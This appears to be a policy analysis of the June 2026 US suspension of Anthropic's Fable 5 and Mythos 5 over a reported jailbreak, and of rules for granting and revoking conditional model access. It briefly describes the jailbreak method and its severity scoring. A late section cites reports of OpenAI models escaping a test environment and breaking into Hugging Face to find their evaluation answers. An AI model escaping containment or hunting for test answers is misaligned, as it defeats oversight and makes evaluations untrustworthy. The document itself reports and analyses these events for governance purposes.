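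Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90-minute deadline after the letter. Herrera and Nolan give the same sequence as Axios, so the earlier deadline is more likely. In either version, customers got no useful warning.

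The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so everyone lost both models. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the letter meant taking the models offline, he called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that the government wanted to stop the release for everyone and used export controls because they were the tool available. If so, better nationality checks would have let Anthropic comply with the letter and keep American users online, but would not have achieved the government's aim of stopping the release for everyone.

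### Why the two sides disagreed

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each calls for a different remedy. Lutnick's letter cited the risk from foreign military intelligence, and if those services could exploit the jailbreak, Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That calls for better customer checks. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which Anthropic could only wait for.

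Officials also objected to Anthropic's behavior. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a government can approve a model and change its mind after seeing new evidence.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes Lutnick's letter for giving no details of the national security concern. The company described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that no provider could currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the researchers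 had asked for the kind of help defenders normally want. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is the best evidence that the order was disproportionate, because a Chinese intelligence agency would hardly need Fable 5 for something a Chinese model could already do. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests, and they cover only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone would extend the technique to more dangerous tasks.

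### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington on 15 June, but the first round of talks ended the next day with the controls still in place. The US official quoted by Axios said that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have thought the old safeguards strong in general and still wanted this gap closed, but the two accounts give very different impressions of the danger.

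Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) acknowledges in a correction that an early report of Fable 5 returning on 18 June with nationality checks was wrong. The restrictions were first eased on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios, and left Fable 5 under the controls.

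The more dangerous model therefore came back first. This makes sense if the main concern is who uses a model, because officials could check a hundred organisations but not the general public. The treatment of foreign employees also mattered. Mythos 5 had only a few users, all organisations that Anthropic knew, yet it had been shut off as completely as Fable 5. Under the June order, an American bank with Indian or French engineers could not have kept using Mythos 5 without screening its own staff. Lutnick removed that problem by exempting the employees along with their employer.

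Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved US organisations, so the end of the licence requirement did not by itself restore access for Anthropic's international partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes Anthropic's talks with the government about those partners' access as still under way.

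The US lifted the restrictions with conditions, but their exact terms are hard to establish. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the contents of a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. According to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report any malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

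Anthropic's announcement confirms the general outline but describes it as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The company promises government testers early access to certain models, computing power for their research, and prompt notice of "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns". The word "significant" gives it more discretion than "any malicious activity", which leaves very little. Since a broken commitment could bring back the controls, the difference should be settled in writing that customers can read.

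### Fast to stop, slow to restart

Anthropic switched off two models worldwide less than five hours after the letter. Restoring access took 14 days for the first customers and more than 18 for the public. Most of the delay was spent deciding what would be safe enough. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. However, neither side had published a test for whether it had done so.

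Nobody seems to have measured the harm to users. The State of AI, a trade website, says that running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model. Legion LegalTech, an American company, alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" damage to its business in its lawsuit against the government, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As the plaintiff, Legion had an obvious reason to describe the damage in strong terms, and it had had Fable 5 for only three days.

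The June shutdown is a poor guide to how much disruption a later one would cause, because the models were so new. Few customers could have rebuilt their work around a model in three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A hospital or grid operator that had used one model for a year would have far more to lose.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but it affected Americans and allies equally. A developer in Ohio and a ministry in Tokyo lost Fable 5 on the same evening. Anthropic has since given itself permission to collect citizenship data, which might let the developer keep access under a future order but would not help the ministry.

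### What should trigger a response

A grant should state which events allow the grantor to restrict access. Some are problems with a recipient, such as a stolen login, a hidden change of owner or use for a forbidden purpose, and these should normally lead to action against that recipient. Others are faults in the model, such as a jailbreak, and may affect everyone who uses it.

Jailbreaks need a measure of severity because people find them in every model. Anthropic is drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people can find it.

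The draft does not specify how to combine these scores, and the method affects the result. For example, if each criterion were scored from 0 to 3 and Anthropic's description is correct, the Amazon bypass might score 0 for giving users nothing that other models lacked, 1 for helping with a narrow task, 3 for taking almost no effort, and 3 for being something many people could have thought of.

*sum: 0 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 out of 12*

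*product: 0 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 0 out of 81*

Adding the scores makes the bypass look fairly serious. Multiplying them is more sensible, because an easy route to an ability that everyone already has adds little danger. If officials were right that the bypass unlocked something new, a score of 2 on the first criterion would raise the product to 18. Most of the June dispute was about that score, so an independent tester should check it first.

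### Graded responses

The grantor can then choose the mildest response that deals with the fault. These terms could go into a licence for hosted access:

| Response | Typical trigger | Notice | Access returns when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a capability | A jailbreak that helps with one kind of attack | None, with an explanation within 24 hours | Testers confirm that a repair works |
| Lower the cap | A sudden rise in use that the recipient has not explained | Two working days | The recipient accounts for it |
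| Suspend one user or recipient | A stolen login, suspected copying, or an undisclosed new owner | Five working days, or none if delay would allow more harm | The recipient fixes the problem or wins an appeal |
| End all access to the model | A jailbreak that unlocks many dangerous abilities and that the provider cannot block | None | Independent testers approve the new safeguards |

Removing a capability was possible in June, because Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The eventual repair extended this to the requests in Amazon's report. Anthropic and the government arrived at this response, the mildest in the table, after more than two weeks of complete shutdown.

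Officials had a reasonable case for going further at first, because jailbreaks get past the provider's filters and they could not assume that a hastily extended filter would hold. A short suspension while testers tried to break the extended filter would have been easier to justify than an indefinite one. The provider could also have blocked every request about software security for a few days, which would have inconvenienced programmers but left the model available for translation, teaching and most office work.

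Lowering a cap suits cases where the evidence is ambiguous. If the Portuguese grid company's use suddenly tripled, its engineers might be responding to an attack on the network, or someone might be collecting answers to train another model. Capping the company's use at its normal daily average would limit any copying while the engineers explained the increase.

A grantor that suspects a recipient of copying the model should suspend the account first and hear the recipient afterwards, because the recipient can gain a lot while the grantor deliberates. At the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a three-day review would have let through almost 9 million more exchanges.

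A suspension should also be legally different from a withdrawal. During a suspension, the recipient keeps its place, its unused allowance and the right to return once it meets a stated test. Withdrawal ends the grant, so the recipient has to apply again. Keeping the two separate lets a grantor act quickly on weak evidence without accusing the recipient of a breach.

### Notice, emergencies and appeal

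The recipient should get enough notice of ordinary changes to move its work. The 180-day licence gives the grid company at least 30 days' warning of a refusal to renew, and the same period would suit a withdrawal for policy reasons. For a suspected breach, five working days gives the recipient time to answer before it loses any access.

An emergency justifies suspending access without notice, but the grantor should have to show afterwards that there was an emergency. A workable rule would require written reasons within 24 hours and end the suspension after seven days unless an independent reviewer confirmed the need for it. Under that rule, the June controls would have lapsed on 19 June unless a reviewer had confirmed they were needed. If some of the reasons are secret, the recipient could receive a summary while a representative with a security clearance sees the full evidence.

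The reviewer should not work for the department that gave the order. CAISI has the technical skill, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls. For a grant to an ally, a panel with one member from each country and a third whom both accept would be more credible. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks what recourse there is for those "on the wrong side of the line". SK Telecom could have used such a panel to argue that a stake its parent group sold in 2009 was no reason to cut off its access, and the White House could have shown that it had better evidence.

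Courts are too slow to be the only route of appeal. Legion sued 11 days into the shutdown, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company then dropped its case. No judge therefore ruled on whether the order was lawful. A panel that had to decide within five working days could have ruled while its decision still mattered. It would need the power to restore access, or at least to move the recipient to a milder restriction, because a ruling against the government would be little use to a company that still had no access.

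### Keeping critical services running

Some recipients can't stop using a model overnight without putting other people at risk. Their first safeguard is an older model they can switch to. Opus 4.8 was available throughout June, and an organisation that had tested its work on both models could have switched in minutes. A licence for a hospital or grid operator should require a fallback and a trial switch every few months to check that it works.

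An older model won't always be good enough. The grid company's engineers might be halfway through repairing a flaw that only the newer model could find, and stopping there could leave the network less safe than before they started. A continuity period would let a few of them finish. For example, the licence could allow 20 of the 200 engineers to continue for 14 days at the normal average:

*20 × 55,600 × 14 ≈ 15.6 million tokens*

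The 15.6 million tokens allowed in the continuity period are less than 1 per cent of the 2 billion in the licence, and the provider could read every exchange and refuse new projects. Even so, this many tokens could be enough for small-scale copying, so a recipient suspected of distillation should have only the older model. The continuity period should not apply where the fault is a jailbreak that exposes everyone, unless the provider can isolate the approved engineers from other users.

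For an encrypted local deployment, the remaining life of the key already works as a continuity period, whether or not the recipient deserves one.

### Rasser's intermediate process

Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) proposes a law for cases like the June shutdown. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, wants Congress to create an independent agency to review the security of frontier models. The agency would conduct a 30-day review of each new model before release. If a credible and urgent threat appeared later, it would conduct a 72-hour emergency review, then issue a temporary order. It would have to get the findings independently validated and publish a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

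Rasser proposes stronger responses to greater dangers. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and closer monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could narrow access and require more logging. A high-risk capability with weak safeguards would justify temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

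Anthropic would have placed the Amazon bypass at the bottom of this scale, and the government would have placed it at or near the top. The scale alone cannot resolve this disagreement, which is why Rasser relies so heavily on a trusted evaluator. He answers the objection that nobody can assess a frontier model in 72 hours by pointing out that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. Anthropic's tests on the Amazon examples suggest this is realistic, because checking whether other models can do the same thing is a fairly limited task.

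The 30-day deadline is too long for a complete shutdown. If the agency had received Amazon's report on the evening of 11 June, its emergency review would have ended on 14 June, but the written determination could have come as late as mid-July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Rasser expects milder restrictions in the meantime, so customers might still have been better off. But an order that cuts off everyone's access to a model should have to pass a review much sooner, for example within the seven-day limit suggested above.

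Rasser's rule that orders lapse is the most useful part of the proposal, because it puts the burden of delay on the government. Anthropic's customers bore that burden under an order that applied "until further notice". However, an overworked agency could let a justified order expire. By his count, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would need about $84 million a year. Without that money, automatic expiry would sometimes put a dangerous model back online because the agency had not finished the paperwork in time.

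Critics also expect AI companies to gain influence over any such agency. Rasser replies that they already have influence, since one chief executive's call to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown. He proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, rules on conflicts of interest and several competing evaluators. These measures would help, but a company would still have good reason to submit a damaging report about a rival.

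Rasser focuses mainly on the relationship between the government and the developer. His scale grades faults in a model, so it helps little with a doubtful recipient like SK Telecom, and he does not propose a continuity period for customers. He wants the United States and its allies to recognise each other's security reviews, which could reduce duplicate testing. An ally would still need its own right to notice and appeal, because a sound review of a model does not show that the grantor treated a particular recipient fairly.

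### Tests for restoring access

The grantor should write the test for restoration when it suspends access, not after the provider proposes a repair. For a jailbreak, the obvious test is whether the technique still works. Anthropic's figure of more than 99 per cent blocked is good, but an attacker can try again. If exactly 99 per cent of attempts failed, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be:

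*1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63*

Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, which matters more than the percentage that get through. A tester should therefore check how much a persistent attacker can learn from many attempts, including reworded ones. The provider should also ban accounts that keep trying.

The test should also measure how much the repair disrupts legitimate users. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though it gives no rate. A repair that blocks a dangerous technique by refusing a tenth of all coding requests may be acceptable for a week but not for a year. The grantor could set a deadline for the provider to deliver a more precise filter.

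If access was withdrawn because of a problem with the recipient, improving the model's safeguards won't solve it. A company that lost access over a stolen login should have to replace its credentials and show who used the old ones. If the recipient changed owners, the grantor would need to repeat its original checks. Access can then return in stages, starting with the people and tasks that carry the least risk, as it did for the organisations on Lutnick's list.

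### What revocation cannot undo

Everyone who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June could keep the text and code it had written for them, and SK Telecom could keep anything it had saved from Mythos.

People also keep what they have learned. An engineer who has repeatedly watched a model find a certain kind of flaw may learn to find it herself, and a contract cannot undo that. Similarly, once the jailbreak is known, attackers can try variations of it on other models, including ones they can download and run without permission.

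Copied weights and student models also keep working after access is revoked. An order to stop using them is effective only if the recipient obeys or a court or police force can reach the machine.

The grantor can still reduce the damage from what the recipient knows. If the Portuguese grid company lost its access under suspicion, the provider or the outside monitor, if either had kept the text, could see which flaws the model had found for the company and tell the software's maker the same day. Once the maker has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the repair, knowing about the flaw is worth very little.

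## Arguments for and against offering such access

A government deciding whether to offer conditional access has to compare it with the alternatives. It could deny foreigners the model, or let the developer sell it to them as an ordinary product or publish the weights. Foreign governments could also jointly build their own model.

| Option | What a foreign user gets | Who can end it | Main drawback |
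| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | Only weaker or rival models | – | Allied defenders go without, and customers look elsewhere |
| Ordinary sale | The same hosted product as domestic customers | The provider, or its government by order | The provider knows little about its users |
| Conditional access | Hosted or encrypted use within agreed limits | The grantor | The recipient depends on the grantor |
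| Open weights | A model it can keep and change | Nobody | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Joint development | A share in a model and a say in how it is run | The partners, under their own rules | It is expensive and takes years |

A December 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that supporters of tight control of AI exports often expected sudden breakthroughs, which would make even a short lead worth protecting. Supporters of wide export often expected AI to change economies over decades, which made market share more important. A third group wanted to trade access for political and technical concessions, and conditional access suits that aim best.

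The case for offering access also depends on the size of the American lead. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a recipient can download a free model and has little reason to accept conditions. If it is large and progress is fast, access is very valuable, but Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the United States to restrict its best models more aggressively, which would make such offers less likely.

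### Helping allies defend themselves

The best argument for sharing access is that it would help allies defend against cyberattacks. Ferren argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that allied defenders should have frontier models, which can find software flaws for them to repair, before attackers get similar ones. He expects attackers to catch up eventually, and cites estimates that China's best models are three to eight months behind. Attacks on allies can also harm the United States, whose bases in Japan rely on local power, water and communications.

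Delays shorten defenders' lead over attackers. The 18-day suspension in June used up about a fifth of that lead if it was three months, or 7 per cent if it was eight. Publishing the weights would help defenders immediately, but attackers would get the model on the same day. An ordinary sale has the same problem to a lesser degree, so conditional access is the better choice for a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

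The advantage shrinks as the list of recipients grows. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider use the model during the grant, and the risks are independent. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is:

*1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39*

With 200 recipients, the probability of at least one leak is about 0.87. Ferren reports that unauthorised use of restricted models was one reason the White House changed course in June, but he would still give the tools to as many defenders as possible. That is reasonable for hosted access, because the provider can close a leaked account and the repairs defenders have already made remain in place. A leak of a local copy could be permanent, so the same calculation supports giving local copies to very few recipients.

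Restrictions on valuable technology can be useful even though, as Chatham House experts argue, they never fully stop it from spreading. If an electricity company needs 60 days to repair a flaw and attackers get a comparable model after 90, the restriction has lasted long enough. Chatham House also notes that the June order shut out foreign AI safety institutes, which reduced the number of people able to look for dangers in the models.

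### Revenue and influence

Foreign sales help pay for the next model, and foreign firms that build on American models are less likely to switch to Chinese ones. The Carnegie Endowment describes a possible precedent in commercial satellites, where American export controls may have helped rival industries grow. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, expects every unpredictable pause in access to push some customers towards Chinese suppliers. According to a memo from Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* project, America's lead gives it only a limited and probably shrinking opportunity to influence how AI spreads.

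This argument supports selling models more than it supports attaching conditions, since every check and cap turns away some customers. It supports conditional access only for models that the government would otherwise bar from export.

Denying access can also drive away researchers. The Indian newspaper Mint points out that America built its lead on global talent as well as capital and computing power. According to the national security publication Lawfare, a lasting ban on foreign nationals would make it very hard for American developers to recruit the foreign researchers they need.

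Supporters of control reply that the lead is worth more than the sales. They warn that a foreign government could steal weights from a data centre on its territory or seize the building. They also warn that more countries at the frontier would give every developer a reason to cut corners on safety. These dangers come mostly from sending chips and weights abroad. Giving access through American data centres avoids them, although distillation could still help a competitor.

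### Access in return for duties

A government may agree to inspections or security rules if it gets a useful model in return. The United Arab Emirates has come closest to this bargain. Chatham House describes the country as giving up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and heavy investment in infrastructure.

The bargain has not protected the Emirates from new controls. The Emirates and Singapore have both signed the American declaration on AI supply chains, but BIS's November 2026 rule still requires licences for advanced chips going to either country. The rule covers chips rather than models, and Holland & Knight describes an exemption for approved Emirati entities, which suggests that the Emirates gained something from the relationship. But a government considering American conditions would want to know exactly what it would get for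 meeting them, which the declaration does not specify.

### Dependence on the grantor

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries without frontier models must choose between dependence and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could take their data, withhold the best capabilities or demand worse terms of trade. If they do not, they could fall behind economically and militarily. Dependence is especially serious in public services because citizens cannot switch to another tax office the way a firm can change suppliers.

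Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, accepted this risk in *Import Imperatives*, an essay from early 2026. He argued that middle powers, countries with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers, needed frontier AI but could not build it, so they should import it under long-term agreements backed by their governments. He thought ordinary API accounts were too unreliable because young companies often change their prices and products. The agreements he proposed would address three risks.

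| Risk | Leicht's remedy | Would it have helped in June 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier raises prices or offers a worse product | Contracts and software that make it easy to change models | Yes, customers could have switched to another model quickly |
| The supplier diverts scarce computing capacity to other uses | Suppliers in several countries, and some domestic computing power | Very little, because capacity was not the problem |
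| The supplier or its government cuts off access | Secure domestic systems for national security work, and a weaker model from a close ally | Partly, if the domestic systems could keep running without the supplier |

Buying from several American companies helps with prices, but it would not protect buyers from a US government order covering all of those companies. Leicht considered a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. In June, however, the United States cut off every foreign user of two models within hours. Fear of a backlash did not prevent the suspension, though it may have helped keep it short.

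A provider can also make a model worse without telling anyone. Ferren reports that Anthropic apologised on 11 June after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the technology. The company had a legitimate reason to resist copying, but a customer flagged by mistake would have had no way of knowing that its answers were being limited. A licence could require notice of such limits, and the recipient could run the same test tasks every week to check for a decline.

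### Coercion and secret criteria

A grantor can use access to coerce a recipient if the recipient cannot manage without the model and the grantor is willing to withdraw access over an unrelated dispute. The June order is weak evidence of that willingness, because it affected Americans too and demanded nothing from foreign governments. But a country that saw how quickly the United States could end access might make concessions before the United States threatened it.

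A State Department warning about Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, is better evidence. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* quotes the department as saying that members can't be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance a competing vision. The warning concerns membership of the group, not access to a model, but if the government applied the same idea of trust to model access, a country could lose access by joining a Chinese-led organisation. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, expects allies to scramble for places on the trusted list.

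Governments have seen similar problems with other technology. *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, a column in the Uruguayan weekly Búsqueda, mentions past restrictions on Ukraine's use of Starlink, the American satellite network on which its army relies. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney cites that case as proof of the danger and has promised to develop more Canadian satellite capacity.

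Secret criteria make coercion and favouritism harder to detect. RUSI warns that the classified threshold and undefined "trusted partners" in June's executive order are moving decisions about access out of open politics. Foreign recipients, unlike Americans, cannot vote against the officials responsible.

Secrecy also stops recipients from learning how to keep their access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that people still disagree about the cause of the June order, and that some blame Anthropic's decision to share a model with SK Telecom. If the jailbreak was the cause, recipients could do little except wait for a repair, but if it was SK Telecom's access, a recipient with Chinese shareholders should worry about its own ownership. The grantor could publish the general criteria and keep only the evidence about particular companies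 secret.

### Access does not make a model safe

A model can cause harm even when an approved user has no bad intentions. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, discusses OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to their own evaluation. It also cites alarming behaviour by Mythos 5 during cyber tests. Britain's AI Security Institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

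Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, writing from Sweden, conclude that countries need a say in how developers train and test models. A customer cannot change what a model learned during training. But outside testers need access to a model to look for dangerous behaviour and warn others.

Most of the conditions in the Portuguese grid company's 180-day licence guard against actions by the company's staff rather than by the model. If the engineers run automated agents, the licence should also require that the agents stay on an isolated network and that a person approve any change to a live control system. These rules would be just as important for an ordinary commercial customer or a user of open weights, but a grantor can make them a condition of access.

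### What other countries have done since June

European politicians responded quickly to the June order. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and CEPA reports that even the most pro-technology members of the European Parliament called it a wake-up call. The order may have strengthened support for the EU's plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and models, but the EU had already announced that plan.

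Other governments were already preparing for limited access. ORF Middle East reports that on 5 May a Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume the country would always get frontier models early.

Kazakhstan has done more to hedge. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and to Shanghai three weeks later to make the country a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. It has also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, while Chinese investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that "everyone is hedging". But joining both organisations does not show which models Kazakhstan's ministries buy, and the country might have joined them without the June order.

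Usage figures are even harder to link to the June order. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order. OpenRouter gives developers access to many models, and its customers choose between them more actively than a typical ministry or bank does.

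American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Perplexity, also use Chinese models (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). These companies would not lose access under an American ban on foreign users, so low prices and the freedom to modify open models probably explain much of the demand. If so, a promise of reliable access would win back only some of the customers who have chosen Chinese models.

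Chinese models may not stay openly available either. MacCarthy says China is moving towards closing its most capable models and limiting them to approved users. A country that left American suppliers to avoid dependence could then have to ask China for conditional access.

### Why easy revocation makes a grant less valuable

Being able to revoke access easily makes the grantor more willing to offer it, but the recipient less willing to rely on it. Suppose a hospital group spends €3 million connecting a model to its systems and saves €500,000 a month by using it. It needs six months of access to recover its costs. If the risk of losing access is 1 per cent a month, the chance of keeping it for six months is:

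*0.99^6 ≈ 0.94*

If the monthly risk is 10 per cent, the chance falls to 0.9^6, or about 0.53. The hospital group could decide not to connect the model at all, even if the grantor never intended to end its access.

The problem is much smaller when the model is used to find software flaws. The Portuguese grid company could use a model for a month, repair the flaws it found and keep the benefit after losing access. Easily revocable grants therefore suit work with lasting results better than services that need the model every day, unless the recipient has a tested replacement.

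Binding notice would reduce the hospital group's losses by giving it time to switch. It would work well against price rises, because the developer controls prices. It would work less well against a shortage of computing power because, Leicht warns, exporters can invent constraints that a contract does not cover. It would help least in a government emergency, because a contract with Anthropic could not stop the Commerce Department from issuing an order, and a promise by the US government would almost certainly include an exception for national security. The notice period would be more credible if the government had to compensate recipients when it used the exception without good reason.

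**Reciprocal duties** would also give the grantor something to lose. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to find a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. The research organisation Forethought similarly argues that liberal democracies with influence over AI should help the United States compete with China in return for continued access.

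The Netherlands could hold back its chip-printing machines whenever an American model went offline, but chip production would suffer and the Dutch manufacturer would lose sales. American legislators are also trying to gain more control over this trade. CEPA reports that they have introduced a bill to extend US export restrictions on Dutch and Japanese machines. Countries with no such position in the supply chain, including most poor ones, would have to offer something else.

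**Pooled bargaining** could help countries that have little leverage alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some choice over their technology. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits. The same group could also demand notice and a right of appeal.

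A country that carried out the threat and kept a model off its market would deny the model to its own citizens. The United States could also break up the group. Suppose five countries insisted on 30 days' notice, and the United States offered one of them immediate access to its newest model without the notice clause. That country would benefit quickly by accepting, and the other four would have a smaller market to bargain with.

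Some countries have cooperated. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement, led by Norway and Finland, in which 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it, but Britain did not. The statement does not commit its signatories to joint purchasing or a common response to a cut-off.

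Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* calls the response to Carney's January appeal for middle powers to unite "distinctly patchy". It gives one example of success, when European leaders prepared trade measures in response to President Trump's threats to take Greenland. Trump dropped the idea of owning the island, although a fierce reaction in financial markets also influenced him. A six-month dispute over one company's AI account would probably not produce the same unity.

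Notice is the most practical of the three remedies for an individual grant. Reciprocal duties and pooled bargaining could make a cut-off less likely, but they depend on governments accepting losses to help a recipient that may be in another country.

### Building a model together

The Oxford blueprint proposes that middle powers address dependency by building frontier models themselves. Under Abecassis and colleagues' plan, they would pool computers, researchers and data, spreading the high fixed cost of training over several countries. Members would have guaranteed access to the resulting models. Withholding a model might also be harder, because members with different interests would have to agree to it.

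Money and computing power are the main obstacles. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Five planned European centres would each add more than 100,000 advanced chips by 2027. If each chip matched an H100, 500,000 of them would be less than half the October 2025 US total.

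American suppliers would sell many of those chips, so the partnership would still depend partly on Washington. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope that distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model, will make it easier to share computers. They acknowledge that distributed training would not create more chips, and that nobody has demonstrated some of the newest methods at the scale of the largest frontier models.

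Leicht has become more favourable to joint development. In his early 2026 essay he saw little reason to think a government-backed project could catch up, and in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) he and Dean Ball advised middle powers to compete at putting frontier AI to use. In May he predicted in *Cut Off* that access would soon be scarce and selective. By July he was arguing that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with him.

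That is $125 billion a year, about six times the blueprint's estimate for one leading cluster in 2028. The figures measure different things, because staying at the frontier requires repeated training runs, many experiments and new hardware. But the gap suggests that governments should not treat the blueprint's figures as the cost of staying competitive.

The partners would also have to decide who else could use their model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht says Washington would object if the partners released open weights about four months behind the frontier, because terrorists could download the model and American companies would have only four months to sell each new system before a free one undercut it. If the partners kept their model closed, countries outside the group would have to ask them for conditional access.

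Joint development could not meet anyone's needs in the next few months. In the meantime, members would still need imported models, and a credible plan to build their own might help them negotiate better terms.

### Access for Chinese firms

The main American developers do not officially serve users in China, and Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Many Chinese researchers and company experts use American models anyway, through foreign intermediaries.

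The United States could try to bargain with legal access. Chinese firms evidently want the models, and a legal route would let providers monitor named accounts instead of trying to track down resellers. In return, China might agree to test its own models for hacking, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks before release. MacCarthy proposes similar common safety tests for American and Chinese models, including open ones, because he thinks cross-border access cannot continue without security guarantees. He does not propose offering access in exchange for China's agreement.

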